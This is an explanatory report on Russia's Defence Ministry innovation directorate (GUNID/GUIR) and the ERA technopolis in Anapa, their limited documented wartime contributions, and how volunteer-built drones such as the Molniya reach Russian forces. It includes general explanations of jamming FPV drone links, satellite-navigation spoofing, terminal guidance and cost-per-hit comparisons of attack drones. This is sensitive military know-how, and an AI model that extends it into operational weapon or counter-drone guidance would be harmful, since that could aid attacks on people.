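# GUNID and the ERA technopolis in Russia's military innovation since 2022

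## What are GUNID and ERA?

GUNID and ERA are parts of the Russian Defence Ministry that help it find new technology and turn it into weapons. GUNID is a ministry directorate that looks for promising research, supports projects and tries to connect the armed forces with institutes and companies that could help them. ERA is a research campus in the Black Sea resort of Anapa, where military and civilian researchers work alongside conscripts. Both existed well before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but the war made several items on their agenda urgent, above all drones and artificial intelligence (AI).

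GUNID is the former name of a directorate that Russia's Ministry of Defence created in February 2013 as the Main Directorate for Research and Technological Support of Advanced Technologies. The Russian abbreviation covers only the first few words of that title. The directorate later became the Main Directorate of Innovative Development, or GUIR. Zysk (2023), in *High Hopes Amid Hard Realities*, a study of Russian military AI, treats the two as one body. The best evidence for the date of the change is a ministry biography of the directorate's head, Alexander Osadchuk, which survives in a reposted French translation (Russian Ministry of Defence, *Osadtchouk Alexandre Vladimirovitch*). It lists him as head of the directorate under its old name from 10 September 2021 and under the new one from 1 November 2021. These are the dates of his posts, not of the renaming, but they suggest that the name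 changed in the autumn of 2021, a few months before the invasion. Wartime sources therefore mostly use GUIR, and a search for GUNID alone will miss them. This section uses "the directorate" for both.

### What the directorate does

The directorate came out of a wider reorganisation. The ministry set up a Defense Solutions Bureau in 2010, and at the end of 2012 the defence minister, Sergei Shoigu, authorised a larger research system to replace it. The Moscow Times' *Defense Ministry Creates New Research System* (April 2013) reported that the system included units of the ministry's Moscow headquarters, regional centres from St Petersburg to Vladivostok, a robotics institute and elements of different branches of the armed forces, all looking for breakthrough technology across the country. The article does not mention GUNID, but given the dates, the directorate was very probably one of the headquarters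 units.

The directorate acts as an organiser. *Advanced military technology in Russia* (Bendett, Boulègue and colleagues, 2021) says that it supports research programmes, monitors new technology in Russia and abroad (especially anything that could threaten national security) and tries to create good conditions for developing weapons. The paper also reports that in 2014 the directorate's head at the time, Colonel Vyacheslav Presnukhin, complained that industry had built many robotic systems without asking what the armed services needed, and that the products were largely useless as a result.

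A later head, Major-General Andrey Goncharov, said that the directorate had dealt with this by opening channels to the military commands and sending its staff to exercises and trials. One such experiment, in 2020, involved a rapidly deployable underwater system to counter saboteurs and small unmanned submersibles. Aerial drones helped relay its signals. Goncharov also reported that a ministry commission on innovative projects assessed 120 projects in 2019 and approved 42 for implementation, though this figure doesn't show how many reached military units.

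The most often cited figure for the directorate is that its cooperation network included more than 1,200 organisations in 2020, among them industrial parks, engineering centres, universities, research institutes and financial bodies. This figure also needs care, because it comes from Goncharov himself and counts organisations the directorate had dealings with. Before the war, Bendett and colleagues doubted whether the ministry could keep track of so many military and civilian partners, and whether a dense, centrally directed network would be good for innovation at all.

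Two other kinds of organisation are easy to confuse with the directorate. One is the Advanced Research Foundation, Russia's nearest equivalent to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that funds risky long-range research. Zysk dates it to 2012, Nikolsky (2018) to 2013. The Foundation works under the government's Military-Industrial Commission, outside the Defence Ministry. According to Nikolsky, it had an annual budget of 3–4 billion roubles, which went mainly on sharing the cost of university projects with both civilian and military uses. *Фонд перспективных исследований в системе оборонных инноваций* (Klabukov, Kramnik and Lebedev, 2013), an early blueprint, describes how the Foundation's role was meant to differ. It was to act as the customer, writing the technical specification and running the programme as far as a prototype. It would then guide the project through production, so that approvals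 and local interests did not stall it. When the ministry launched its own research system in 2013, a general told reporters that it would not duplicate the Foundation's work, because it would concentrate on military technology. The Marker ground robot, one of the best-known Russian experiments in autonomy, is a project of the Foundation, not the directorate.

The other kind is the arms industry, which designs and builds Russian weapons. Johan Engvall of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told Europe Diplomatic Magazine that Russia has about 600 military research and development organisations. Research institutes do applied work, design bureaus produce prototypes, and "scientific production" organisations combine research with a factory. Many of these organisations belong to state holding companies such as Rostec. If the directorate contributes to a given drone, it probably does so by spotting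 the idea, arranging a trial or introducing the maker to a military customer, and such contributions leave few public traces.

### ERA

ERA is more tangible, since it has buildings, laboratories and staff. Shoigu approved the concept on 18 December 2017, and President Vladimir Putin signed the founding decree, No. 364, on 25 June 2018. The site was a 17-hectare former ministry resort. Nikolsky wrote that summer that ERA was due to launch in September 2018 and that construction was due to finish in 2020.

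ERA was meant to speed up development. Colonel Fedor Dedus, its first head, said that new military and dual-use equipment should take no more than three years to develop, instead of the average five to ten. He argued that after five to ten years, advances in information technology had often made a system obsolete. Even three years is a long time in a war, since a project that began on the day of the invasion and took the full three years would have been ready in February 2025.

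The campus has three clusters:

- The research cluster does laboratory experiments and simulation. As of 2021 it worked in 14 fields, among them AI, robotics, machine vision, information security, small spacecraft and "weapons based on new physical principles", a Russian term that takes in directed-energy and electromagnetic weapons.
- The education cluster trains military personnel, cadets and students from civilian universities.
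- The production cluster builds prototypes. Its centre is the Kulibin workshop, which makes experimental and small-batch equipment from designs by ERA and its partners. According to Zysk, it can work metal and carbon materials, print parts in plastic, metal and ceramics, and develop and test batteries and small spacecraft.

Neither electronic warfare nor defence against drones is a separate field on the list of 14. ERA did have a route into electronic warfare through its partners, which included Sozvezdie, a leading Russian maker of jamming equipment, as well as the Kalashnikov arms concern and the aircraft maker Sukhoi.

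AI had a more formal place at ERA, with its own laboratory, which a ministry conference recommended in 2018 and which opened in September 2019. Andrei Morozov, a deputy head of ERA, said that almost all of the campus's research used AI, as a means rather than an end in itself. In 2019 the ministry listed machine vision, autonomous drone control, telemedicine and medical diagnosis among the more prominent results. Examples of actual hardware are harder to find. *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia* (Edmonds, Bendett and colleagues, 2021) includes a long inventory of Russian unmanned systems, compiled from open sources. It credits ERA and a company called Detsima with jointly developing a small reconnaissance quadcopter named Nanorazvedchik ("nano-scout"), which was still a prototype in 2021.

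Conscripts do much of the work at ERA. Since 2013 the ministry has formed "science companies", units in which conscripts do research during their military service, and it later moved some of them to Anapa. Eight companies were working there by March 2021. They did research for ERA and for particular military customers, including the Aerospace Forces, the military topographers, the directorate responsible for nuclear warheads and GUNID. Many of the conscripts stay on at ministry research institutes after their service, which helps with the defence sector's shortage of specialists. A drawback is that the staff of a science company turns over with each draft.

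### How the parts fit together

ERA may belong to the directorate. Bendett and colleagues state that the directorate coordinates research at ERA. Another sign of close ties is that a deputy head of the directorate, Colonel Dmitry Terebov, explained the aims of a scientific journal that ERA and the Kurchatov Institute, Russia's main nuclear research centre, planned for the campus.

But the directorate's coordinating role gives it less authority than command would, and other bodies also oversee ERA. In 2021 a council under Yury Borisov, then a deputy prime minister, managed the campus, with seats for the ministry, state corporations, the Kurchatov Institute and the Advanced Research Foundation. Mikhail Kovalchuk, the Kurchatov Institute's president, was in overall charge of research, while specialised military bodies provided scientific direction. The ministry's AI department, created in 2021,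 also planned to test projects there. So the directorate may have contributed to a prototype from Anapa, or the prototype may have come through one of these other bodies. The published accounts do not set out a chain of command that would show which.

The position of the ministry's robotics testing centre, in full the Main Research and Testing Centre of Robotics, is even less clear. *Main Research and Testing Center of Robotics of the MoD RF*, an entry in the trade directory Army Guide, traces the centre to a ministerial decision of 27 November 2012 and says it began work on 1 June 2013, as part of the same new research system that The Moscow Times described. The centre is the ministry's lead organisation for research on military robots and also tests them. It and the directorate came out of the same reform, only months apart. Zysk lists the centre among several that the ministry operates,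 and writes separately that the directorate coordinates the ministry's whole innovation infrastructure, which would loosely include the centre. None of these sources says that the centre reports to the directorate, so it is safer to attribute its work to the ministry.

### Drones, jamming and autonomy

Judging what either body has contributed requires some knowledge of the weapons. An FPV ("first-person view") drone is a small aircraft, usually with four rotors, that a pilot steers by watching live video from its camera, often through goggles. Adding an explosive charge makes it a cheap one-way weapon. A loitering munition is also a one-way weapon, but it is typically larger, has wings, and can circle over an area until its operator finds a target. In 2021, Edmonds and colleagues listed two Russian models, the Lancet-3 and the Kub, as fielded prototypes made by Rostec.

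An ordinary FPV drone depends on two radio links, one carrying the pilot's commands to the drone and the other carrying video back. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequency as a link so that the receiver can't pick out the real signal. Whether this works depends largely on distance, because in open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of the distance it has travelled. If the pilot is ten kilometres from the drone and a jammer of equal power is one kilometre from it, the noise reaches the drone a hundred times stronger than the commands. An attacking drone flies away from its pilot and towards the defenders, so its control link is weakest where the jamming is strongest. The video link tends to fail there too, even without a jammer, because hills and buildings block the signal as the drone descends.

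Satellite navigation is easier to disrupt. The satellites are some 20,000 kilometres up, so their signals arrive extremely faint and a modest transmitter can drown them out. Spoofing, a more elaborate attack, broadcasts false satellite signals so that the drone miscalculates its position. Such jamming has little effect on an FPV pilot who can see the ground, but it can badly mislead a long-range drone following a programmed route. Designers can add inertial navigation, which works out position from the drone's measured movements and needs no outside signal, though its errors grow with time.

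Jamming is also the main practical reason for giving a drone some ability to act alone. A remotely controlled drone is usually lost if its link to the pilot fails. With terminal guidance, a person still finds and chooses the target and marks it on the screen. Onboard software then tracks that patch of the image and steers towards it, so the drone does not need a link for the last few hundred metres. Full autonomy is a much bigger step, because after launch the weapon finds, identifies and attacks a target with no human decision. Tracking an object that a person has already picked out is a fairly narrow problem in image processing. Telling a military truck from a civilian one, in bad light and under camouflage, is much harder, and a mistake can kill the wrong people.

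Public announcements tend to blur these differences, though Zysk explains that Russian writers distinguish between "automation", which covers remotely controlled and semi-autonomous weapons, and "intellectualization", which means building in machine learning. Edmonds and colleagues found that reports often credited a system with "AI components" but gave little or no further detail. For example, the developer of the POM-3 landmine said it could tell a soldier from a farmer by the vibrations of their footsteps. Sea mines and other weapons have long matched signatures in this way, and Edmonds and colleagues found it unclear what part of the POM-3 was AI. They also noted that human operators controlled every stage of flight for drones already in service.

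## What have the directorate and ERA done for the war?

There is little public evidence that the directorate or ERA has contributed to the war. The clearest candidate is Stupor, an anti-drone gun that Russian forces have reportedly used in Ukraine, but it came from the ministry's robotics testing centre and has no established link to either body. No drone or jammer from ERA or its Kulibin workshop appears to have a similar record of reported use. The remaining evidence is mostly official statements about projects, plans and a new AI department. Much Russian military research is secret, so both bodies may have done more than is publicly known.

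### The Stupor anti-drone gun

The robotics testing centre showed a model of Stupor at an arms exhibition near Moscow in August 2017, according to *Russian Defense Ministry develops electromagnetic gun to counter drones* (2017), a report by the state news agency TASS. ERA can't have originated the design, because Putin signed its founding decree ten months later. TASS called Stupor an "electromagnetic gun", but it works more like a portable jammer than a device for burning out circuits. The operator points it at a drone in plain sight, and its pulses block the control link. It has a range of 2 kilometres and covers a 20-degree sector, which is about 700 metres wide at full range, so the aim can be fairly rough.

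The claim that troops used Stupor in Ukraine comes from one anonymous source. In July 2022, a person "in defense circles" told TASS (*Russia uses top-notch electromagnetic guns to 'stun' drones in Ukraine op*) that Russian forces had used it against Ukrainian drones for the first time, with some success in the west of the self-proclaimed Donetsk People's Republic. The source called it fairly effective and easy to use but didn't say how many drones it had brought down, and TASS had obtained no official comment.

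The Atlas News, a minor outlet, describes a state-media photograph of a Russian National Guard soldier near the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, apparently with a Stupor anti-drone gun. The photograph is reasonable evidence that the gun reached Russian forces in occupied Ukraine, but not of how well it works. The gun's main function, blocking radio control, would have no effect on a drone that receives its commands through a fibre-optic cable.

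It is also unclear who makes Stupor. МЧС России's *Занятия по работе с новым прибором «Ака сигнум MFD»* (2018), a notice from Russia's Emergencies Ministry, describes a session at which staff of two firms, Aka and Lokmas, taught the ministry's explosives and dog-handling specialists to use Stupor and another device. The other device carries Aka's name, so Lokmas may have helped make Stupor, though the notice doesn't state this. Unmanned Airspace reported that the state agency RIA Novosti later credited a larger counter-drone system, also named Stupor, to a company of the same name. This system can supposedly detect drones more than 5 kilometres away and operate by itself. It is unclear whether it was developed from the centre's gun.

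The ministry therefore gets the credit for Stupor, a pre-war design for which the war created a need. Crediting the directorate would require evidence that it supervised the centre or promoted the gun.

### What a survey of ground robots found

Secrecy could explain why ERA's name is missing from accounts of weapons at the front. A survey of Russian ground robots partly tests this explanation. In *Російські наземні роботизовані комплекси (НРК) у війні Росії проти України*, the Kyiv research group StateWatch (2026) identified 32 models, found the makers of 29 and recorded at least 20 types in combat use. It credited none of them to the directorate, ERA or the robotics testing centre. StateWatch relied mainly on Russian media, social networks and company registers, so it would probably miss a directorate official introducing an inventor to a military customer, but would be less likely to miss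 a robot that ERA had designed.

The "Kulibin club" named in the survey, which helped to develop several of the robots, belongs to the People's Front, a pro-government movement. It is separate from ERA's Kulibin workshop.

Other parts of the military do appear in the public record. The Omsk Armoured Engineering Institute developed Omich, a tracked robot that carries supplies, wounded soldiers or weapons, and the company RENG manufactures it. According to reports from 2025, Russia's southern group of forces was actively using it. A military institute's work can evidently become public when it helps design something that troops use, which makes ERA's absence a little more significant.

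The Defence Ministry's Special Design Bureau, a state company, has a mixed record. Its Uran-6 mine-clearing robot worked in Mariupol in 2022 and in Russia's Kursk region in 2024. Its armed robot, the Uran-9, lost contact with its operator 19 times during trials in Syria, and its cannon fired late and could not fire on the move. Although the army planned to put the Uran-9 into experimental service, StateWatch found no sign of it at the front in Ukraine.

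### Counting projects

According to official sources cited by Zysk, the directorate had supported more than 500 projects as of September 2022, and 222 of these were due for completion and implementation that year. The figures appear in a chapter on military AI, but Zysk doesn't say that every project involved AI.

The 222 is a target, and Zysk does not say how many projects the directorate finished. Even that figure would not show how many reached the front. A project can end in a study, software, a new material or a prototype. A prototype then has to pass trials, win an order and go into production, and troops have to learn to use it. The armed forces can drop it at any of these stages.

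Marker, the Advanced Research Foundation's ground robot, stalled late in development. In early 2023 Russian state media covered preparations for a volunteer group to test it in the Donbas. In December 2024 Dmitry Rogozin, who had publicised the robot, said that the military customer had lost interest at the demonstration stage. Marker could appear in a list of projects as funded, completed and demonstrated, but StateWatch still classes it as experimental.

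Many of the 222 projects were probably under way before the invasion, so the total is a poor measure of how the directorate responded to the war. Even at ERA's target pace of three years, a project due for completion in 2022 would have begun in about 2019, though some software and small modifications take much less time.

The word "supported" is also a problem, because it could mean anything from paying for some of the work to tracking its progress. A factory or another military body could count the same project as its own, and without a list of names, outsiders cannot tell these cases apart.

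### The AI department

The AI department's origin is better documented. Mikhail Osyko, a member of Russia's Military-Industrial Commission, announced plans for it in May 2021 and said it would have its own budget. On 17 August 2022 Osadchuk, the head of the directorate, said at the Army-2022 exhibition that the department now existed and would intensify work on AI for weapons, as Buchaniec (2022) reported for the defence news site C4ISRNET.

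Zysk dates the department to 2021. She may mean the decision to create it, since one of the two articles she cites has a headline about the ministry's plan to do so. Either way, the plan predates the full-scale war.

According to Zysk, the department was a response to a view that the ministry was doing too little to put AI to practical use. Its head, Vasily Yelistratov, wanted it to keep a database of relevant AI technologies. Experts would assess the entries and recommend promising ones for the defence sector to work on. Projects that passed would then go to ERA for trials.

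Much useful AI comes from civilian companies and universities that may not know what the army needs, while officers may not know what is available. In theory, a database could connect them, and trials at a military site could expose weaknesses before the ministry placed an order.

The route Zysk describes stops at ERA. A successful system would still need a military customer and a factory to mass-produce it. Zysk gives no deadlines for the review and doesn't say how many projects passed it. Neither she nor Buchaniec names a weapon that came through the process. Zysk was writing only months after Osadchuk's announcement, so the lack of results in her study doesn't show that the process failed. The department's place in the ministry is also unclear. Osadchuk's announcement suggests that it is closely connected to the directorate, but Buchaniec doesn't report that it answers to Osadchuk.

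The evidence on ERA's own AI work is similar. Zysk lists a search-and-rescue drone among ERA's research programmes. Its onboard software is meant to analyse a scene and recognise people who "pose a threat to society", such as "terrorists". Software that finds people from the air would be useful in combat, but Zysk doesn't report that ERA finished the drone or that anyone flew it in Ukraine.

### Leadership since 2022

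Osadchuk headed the directorate when the full-scale war began and still did in August 2022. It is unclear who leads the directorate and ERA in late 2026, or whether Andrei Belousov, an economist who replaced Shoigu as defence minister in May 2024, has reorganised either body. Belousov has changed a good deal around them, so the lack of information is not evidence that they have stayed the same.

In October 2025 Belousov announced that Vasily Osmakov, previously first deputy minister of industry and trade, had become a deputy defence minister. Analysts saw the appointment as part of a push for a more civilian style of management, according to The Moscow Times' *Defense Minister Confirms New Civilian Deputy as Leadership Overhaul Continues* (2025). Osmakov's background in industry might suit him to overseeing innovation, but he replaced an officer responsible for international military cooperation,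 so the appointment alone doesn't show who supervises the directorate.

Belousov's changes to drone work are closer to ERA's field. According to T-invariant's *"Sovereign" Means Military*, the ministry began to bring drone work that had relied heavily on private initiative into a new branch of the armed forces, and Belousov created Rubicon, a centre for advanced drone technology, in August 2024. The article also names two civilian universities, the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and ITMO University in St Petersburg, as pioneers in drone swarms. By late 2024 other institutions were doing at least part of the work planned for ERA, though ERA may have been helping them.

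### Does central direction help?

Zysk's criticism in 2023 covered Russian AI development as a whole, not only the directorate. The state pays for most of this work, and she argued that officials are likely to choose projects for political reasons rather than the strength of the ideas. Preferential state funding also weakens competition and gives developers less reason to take risks. Bureaucracy, corruption and poor protection for intellectual property make these problems worse.

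Zysk also pointed to shortages of money and people. A 2019 government plan estimated that Russia needed 56.8 billion roubles for AI through 2024. The revised plan of December 2022 allotted about 24.6 billion through 2030. These were civilian plans, and she could not tell whether military spending had followed the same pattern.

The loss of specialists threatens a place like ERA more directly. Skilled researchers and programmers left Russia after the invasion, and more followed when mobilisation began in September 2022. ERA already had fewer staff than planned, with eight science companies instead of the 20 that the ministry had intended to move there by 2020. The ministry offered service housing in Anapa to officers and civilian employees to make the work more attractive. Zysk doubted that such incentives would make much difference in an increasingly repressive country with a deteriorating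 economy.

The ministry still has a reasonable case for coordination. Yelistratov argued that it could adapt civilian technology for the army and pass military technology back to civilian industry, which mattered more after sanctions cut off foreign suppliers. A central buyer can also set standards and reject bad equipment. T-invariant reports that up to a third of the drones in large shipments may fail to launch or crash immediately, and calls this a key reason for the ministry's move towards central control. Zysk herself accepts that high-level support has helped overcome the armed forces' resistance to change.

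The history of ground robots supports some of her criticism. StateWatch reports accusations of embezzlement against the Special Design Bureau and two of its contractors over the development of the Uran series. It also found that development was moving from state arms plants to private companies and public-private partnerships. But the state still pays for some of the newer work. The Advanced Research Foundation agreed in late 2024 to finance projects from the People's Front's Kulibin club, and StateWatch says that Omich received money through this arrangement. The robots' record is therefore stronger evidence against the older state design bureaus than against central funding. It is even weaker evidence for judging the directorate, which doesn't design or build weapons.

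## How do volunteers' and private firms' inventions reach the army?

Some of the drones and jammers that Russian troops use began with volunteers or small companies. Typically, a few engineers build a device in close contact with soldiers, who try it at the front. If it works, the state may pay a company to mass-produce it. Neither GUNID nor ERA has a documented role in the best-known case, the Molniya drone, although either could have helped.

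### The Molniya drone

The Molniya ("lightning") is a cheap winged attack drone with a foam and plywood body. Troops launch it from a catapult, and the pilot steers it through a nose camera, much like an FPV drone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (Bondar, 2026), a study for the Washington think tank CSIS, traces the Molniya to small teams of engineers and volunteers working in garages. They belonged to the people's defence industry and worked outside the ministry's normal purchasing system. They wanted a long-range substitute for expensive loitering munitions, built from civilian parts that sanctions could not easily block. StateWatch reports that captured Molniyas contain mostly Chinese components, such as Caddx cameras and SpeedyBee flight controllers, along with some Western microchips.

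Accounts of the Molniya drone's first use differ. Bondar dates the first reports of Molniyas in battle to May 2024. Militarnyi's *Lightning 13*, an article from a Ukrainian defence news site, also places the first mention of the drone in that spring, but dates its first combat use to 12 November 2024, when one hit a high-rise building in Kharkiv. The May reports may have described trials, or attacks at the front that drew less attention than a strike on a city. By either account, the drone was in combat within months of its first public mention. That looks quick compared with ERA's three-year target, though work on the Molniya must have started some time before anyone reported it.

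According to Russian military bloggers cited by Bondar, the government then paid to expand production, after which a company called Sudoplatov took charge of serial manufacture. UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian government-backed outlet, names Atlant Aero as the developer. Both accounts could be right if Atlant Aero developed the drone and Sudoplatov organised production. Bondar doesn't identify the office that approved the money. The directorate could have recommended the project, but nothing in this account suggests that it did. StateWatch reports that in 2024 and 2025 the ministry promoted a "decentralized" way of making drones, with dozens of small production hubs buying commercial parts quickly.

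Some public money for drones comes from outside the ministry, in much larger sums than the older innovation bodies had. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, found that Moscow's city government granted 61.29 billion roubles ($758 million) to the drone supplier UAMOC under a March 2024 agreement. The grant covered components, research and the sale of equipment on favourable terms. It equals at least 15 years of the Advanced Research Foundation's budget at the level Nikolsky gave in 2018.

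The Molniya changed quickly once it was in use. The first model carried a few kilograms over 30–40 kilometres. The Molniya-2 has two engines, a heavier payload and a range of up to 80 kilometres. In December 2025 Ukrainian military intelligence published details of a reconnaissance version, the Molniya-2R, with a stabilised camera and a Starlink satellite terminal, according to ArmyInform's *Enemy adapted the “Molniya” drone for Aerial Reconnaissance* (2025). UNITED24 Media also mentions reports of a version controlled by fibre-optic cable and of a Molniya that carried smaller FPV drones to Kharkiv and released them there. Later models can steer themselves in the final part of an attack.

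### What a Molniya costs

Bondar puts the price of the early Molniya at about $300 and of one with better optics and a satellite link at about $5,000. Militarnyi estimates that the Molniya-2 costs up to $1,600. The Lancet, which Bondar considers similar in capability, costs around $50,000.

In September 2025 Russian forces reportedly launched about 2,200 Molniya-2s and about 400 Lancets. At $1,600 to $5,000 each, the Molniyas would have cost about $3.5 million to $11 million, compared with $20 million for the Lancets. The launch counts appear to come from a Russian news site, so they are probably rough.

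Bondar doesn't report how many of the launched drones reached a target. An army cares about the cost of each hit, which is the price of a drone divided by the share of drones that hit. If half of all Lancets hit, each hit costs $100,000. A $5,000 Molniya would match this if one in 20 hit, and a $1,600 Molniya if about one in 60 did. The Molniya could therefore be far less accurate than the Lancet and still be the better buy, as long as its hits did comparable damage.

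Ukrainian developers copied the design, so they evidently think well of it. Their version, the Blyskavka, carries up to 8 kilograms and flies up to 40 kilometres, according to UNITED24 Media. A fundraising campaign sought $300,000 for 350 of them, or about $860 each.

Bondar describes hundreds of garage projects like the Molniya in the people's defence industry, and singles it out because it won government support for mass production. Failed projects attract less attention, and one success is not enough to calculate how often such projects succeed.

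The Molniya, a foam drone full of commercial electronics, also isn't advanced technology. The London think tank Chatham House (2025) found that Russia's arms industry was struggling to build genuinely new systems and was relying on Soviet-era designs and research. The Molniya is consistent with that finding. It solved a pressing problem cheaply, without the research that a campus like ERA exists to do.

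Private ownership doesn't guarantee this kind of speed. Kronshtadt, a private company, makes the large Orion drone and depends heavily on state contracts. Ukrainian forces have repeatedly shot Orions down. By August 2025 Kronshtadt had lost a strategic investor and faced mounting debts and lawsuits from subcontractors, and industry observers thought it was heading for bankruptcy. Bondar blames sanctions, long development cycles, bureaucracy and the company's habit of promising more than it could build.

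### Project Archangel

Volunteers have also trained the people who use the new weapons. When the full-scale invasion began, the Russian army had no organised drone training, and its supply of drones was erratic. The entrepreneur Mikhail Filippov founded Project Archangel in 2022 as a small group of drone engineers with a training programme. According to Bondar, it has since opened centres in about 20 Russian cities and in occupied Ukraine, and has trained thousands of soldiers, reservists and civilians who planned to enlist. Courses usually last two to three months, whereas some contract soldiers reach the front after only three weeks of army training in total.

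A training centre is also a good place to improve equipment, because instructors with recent combat experience can point out a fault to an engineer and then teach the next class on a corrected version. Archangel's engineers developed a counter-drone system of the same name, and its centres teach Glaz/Groza, software for coordinating reconnaissance and strikes. But much of the information about this equipment comes from Archangel's own Telegram channel, and Bondar gives no independent figures for how many drones the counter-drone system has stopped.

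In August 2025 Archangel partnered with Kalashnikov to assess drones from independent developers, pick designs for larger-scale production and help prepare operators and instructors. This is close to the directorate's own job. If the partnership works as planned, an inventor with a good drone could get a trial, a factory and trained users without approaching the directorate. The ministry would presumably still have to place the orders. Bondar doesn't name a drone that had gone into production this way.

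### Start-ups and their complaints

Another group of suppliers came from a civilian programme. Putin announced the National Technology Initiative in 2014 to make Russia a technological leader, and by 2021 it had received 50 billion roubles from the state budget. *Who and How Involves Russian Startups in Defense Order Work*, an investigation by the independent Russian outlet IStories, found that several of the drone companies the initiative supported had turned to military work.

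One of them, Future Lab in Yekaterinburg, was previously known for a drone that repairs power lines. The Initiative's support for the company included 300 million roubles from the budget, and the Initiative now owns 54% of it. Future Lab's Mukha and Muravey drones look identical to the Hornet and Dragonfly, which a drone academy linked to the company markets for dropping ammunition and laying mines. A representative of the academy said that troops were using both successfully in Ukraine. The academy has an interest in saying so, and IStories could not establish how many had gone to the front. Future Lab said in November 2024 that it made about 100 drones a month, far fewer than the 2,200 Molniya-2s that Russian forces reportedly launched in one month of 2025.

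Another company, Integral Robotic Technologies, sells a foam attack drone called the Scout. IStories found that it matched a Chinese model aircraft in appearance, dimensions and construction, and the military analyst Pavel Luzin thought it might be the Chinese product. A product that reaches the army as a start-up's own invention may therefore be a renamed import, which can still be useful to soldiers but reflects little Russian research.

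The start-ups' complaints changed with the war. Future Lab's chief engineer, Alexei Sokolov, said that government agencies had been wary of signing contracts for its innovative products because of peculiarities in federal law. IStories could find only two state contracts in the company's history. The company then came to depend on military demand, and its revenue rose from 22 million roubles to 317 million in 2023. At the end of that year, a representative said that the Russian drone market consisted of drones for the war and drones for education, and that everything else was scattered one-off orders.

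Officials have acknowledged some of the problems. In June 2024 Alexei Dyumin, an aide to Putin, called for better coordination between the Defence Ministry, the regions and regional businesses in developing drones and electronic equipment. Belousov agreed that deliveries needed streamlining, according to Interfax's *Belousov, Dyumin discuss better coordination between regions, business, Russian Defense Ministry*. The Russian Defence Ministry's *Andrei Belousov and Aleksei Dyumin hold joint meeting on supplying drones* (2024) reports that the meeting also covered training. Belousov has separately told military correspondents that he is fully satisfied with decentralised, "garage-level" production of drones and electronic warfare equipment. These statements address complaints about supply but not Sokolov's point about contract law.

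Belousov was a patron of the National Technology Initiative when he served in the government, which may explain why he is comfortable with this model. The start-ups would still benefit from a military body that told them what troops need and arranged honest trials, and the directorate would be an obvious choice. But the directorate has competition even in hosting start-ups. In August 2026, CNews reported, the Centre for Unmanned Systems and Technologies, a Russian drone organisation, promised to build 100,000 square metres of technology parks for developers of dual-use equipment within five years. The planned investment is 25 billion roubles.

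### What ERA and the directorate did with outside inventions

ERA's best-publicised contact with the people's defence industry came in June 2024, when Denis Manturov, a deputy prime minister, attended a strategy session at the campus. The exhibition there included attack and reconnaissance drones, robots, drone detectors, electronic warfare systems, communication relays and exoskeletons. Manturov told developers they now had days to revise a design, when they might once have had months.

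Large companies also exhibited, so an item's presence at the exhibition does not prove that volunteers made it. The Kalashnikov concern showed a new field uniform and body armour, and its press service credited the set to a firm called Triada-TKO, according to www1.ru's *Manturov Shown Promising Military Equipment Set from Kalashnikov* (2024).

ERA hosted the session and may also have helped finalise some inventions. A www1.ru report on the session describes ERA as a "single window" for new ideas, where specialists finalise promising samples, including some from the people's defence industry. This description seems to reflect the official view, since it follows remarks by Yunus-Bek Yevkurov, a deputy defence minister. The report doesn't name a device that ERA improved, give any test results or mention funding.

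An undated directory listing, spbtech.ru's *ERA Fund*, describes a venture capital fund that invests up to 200 million roubles in a project, opens ERA's laboratories and production facilities to the developers and helps them deal with the ministry. Applicants need a working experimental prototype, which many garage teams would have. The fund could have financed the June exhibits, but the listing names no projects and nothing in it connects the fund with those exhibits. Manturov visited ERA again later, on 6 February, but the remarks TASS reported were about treating wounded soldiers.

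On 26 July 2024, a month after the session, the ministry's board on innovations and technologies met at the Patriot exhibition centre near Moscow. Colonel Yury Veselov, a deputy head of the directorate, led the meeting. According to the Russian Defence Ministry (2024), the board considered proposals from military commands, reviewed projects from Russian organisations and heard reports on progress in introducing domestic equipment to units. Companies, research centres and educational institutions also presented their latest models. The ministry's announcement still used a version of the directorate's old name.

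This is unusually direct evidence of the directorate at work during the war. The directorate helped choose among outside projects and apparently had some way of learning what happened to equipment after delivery. Because the ministry named no companies or products, the meeting can't be connected to any particular weapon. A board that meets to review proposals would struggle to keep up with developers who, in Manturov's words, count revision time in days. It could be more useful later for deciding which of several similar drones the army should standardise.

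### Rubicon and the Unmanned Systems Forces

The ministry has also brought in volunteers along with their methods. When it set up Rubicon, it took over parts of experienced volunteer drone units, including Judgement Day and Judgement Night. Bondar thinks the ministry modelled Rubicon partly on Project Archangel. Its operators fight, then go to other sectors to set up drone schools and pass on what has worked.

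Ukrainian units reported abrupt changes in Russian tactics and better coordination where Rubicon operated. Its crews hunted Ukrainian drones, especially heavy bombers, and the supplies, antennas and satellite terminals that kept Ukrainian drone teams working. The Ukrainian reports are fairly strong evidence because they come from the people under attack rather than from the Russian ministry, but they don't compare losses before and after Rubicon arrived. Rubicon also started with some of the best operators available, so part of its success may be due to gathering them in one place, and some of the units they left may have become weaker.

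Belousov announced the Unmanned Systems Forces in December 2024, and Rubicon later became the new branch's leading formation. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare* dates Putin's order establishing the branch to the autumn of 2025 and expects the planned wider reform to produce around 190 battalions. The pace of the reform will depend on the war. The branch may also get its own military academy, possibly as early as 2027.

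The new branch already uses volunteer designs in its training. Its trainees used Molniyas, among other drones, according to a TASS report cited by the defence publisher Janes. Younger Russians get some of the same instruction. The state-backed Voin Center, which gives military training to schoolchildren and students, teaches its instructors to use Glaz/Groza, the software in Archangel's courses. Stepanenko, Mappes and colleagues (2025), analysts at the Institute for the Study of War (ISW) in Washington, also describe several Kremlin programmes that introduce schoolchildren to making and operating combat drones.

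Central control should make it easier to share tactics and supply parts. The Estonian service expects it to consolidate the many improvised units that formed during the war. But ISW's *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations* reports that the ministry's plans included absorbing informal units and moving volunteer development and procurement projects into its own bureaucracy. A workshop that can now change a drone after a phone call from the front might then have to wait for official approval.

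The directorate could benefit from a single branch for drones, which gives it the clear customer it lacked when each unit found its own suppliers. But it could also lose work to Rubicon, which can test equipment in battle, under real jamming and weather, and whose instructors can spread good designs themselves. That would leave the directorate with slower work, such as common standards and longer research projects, and with fields that have no equivalent of Rubicon.

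### How well do the drones and counter-drone weapons work?

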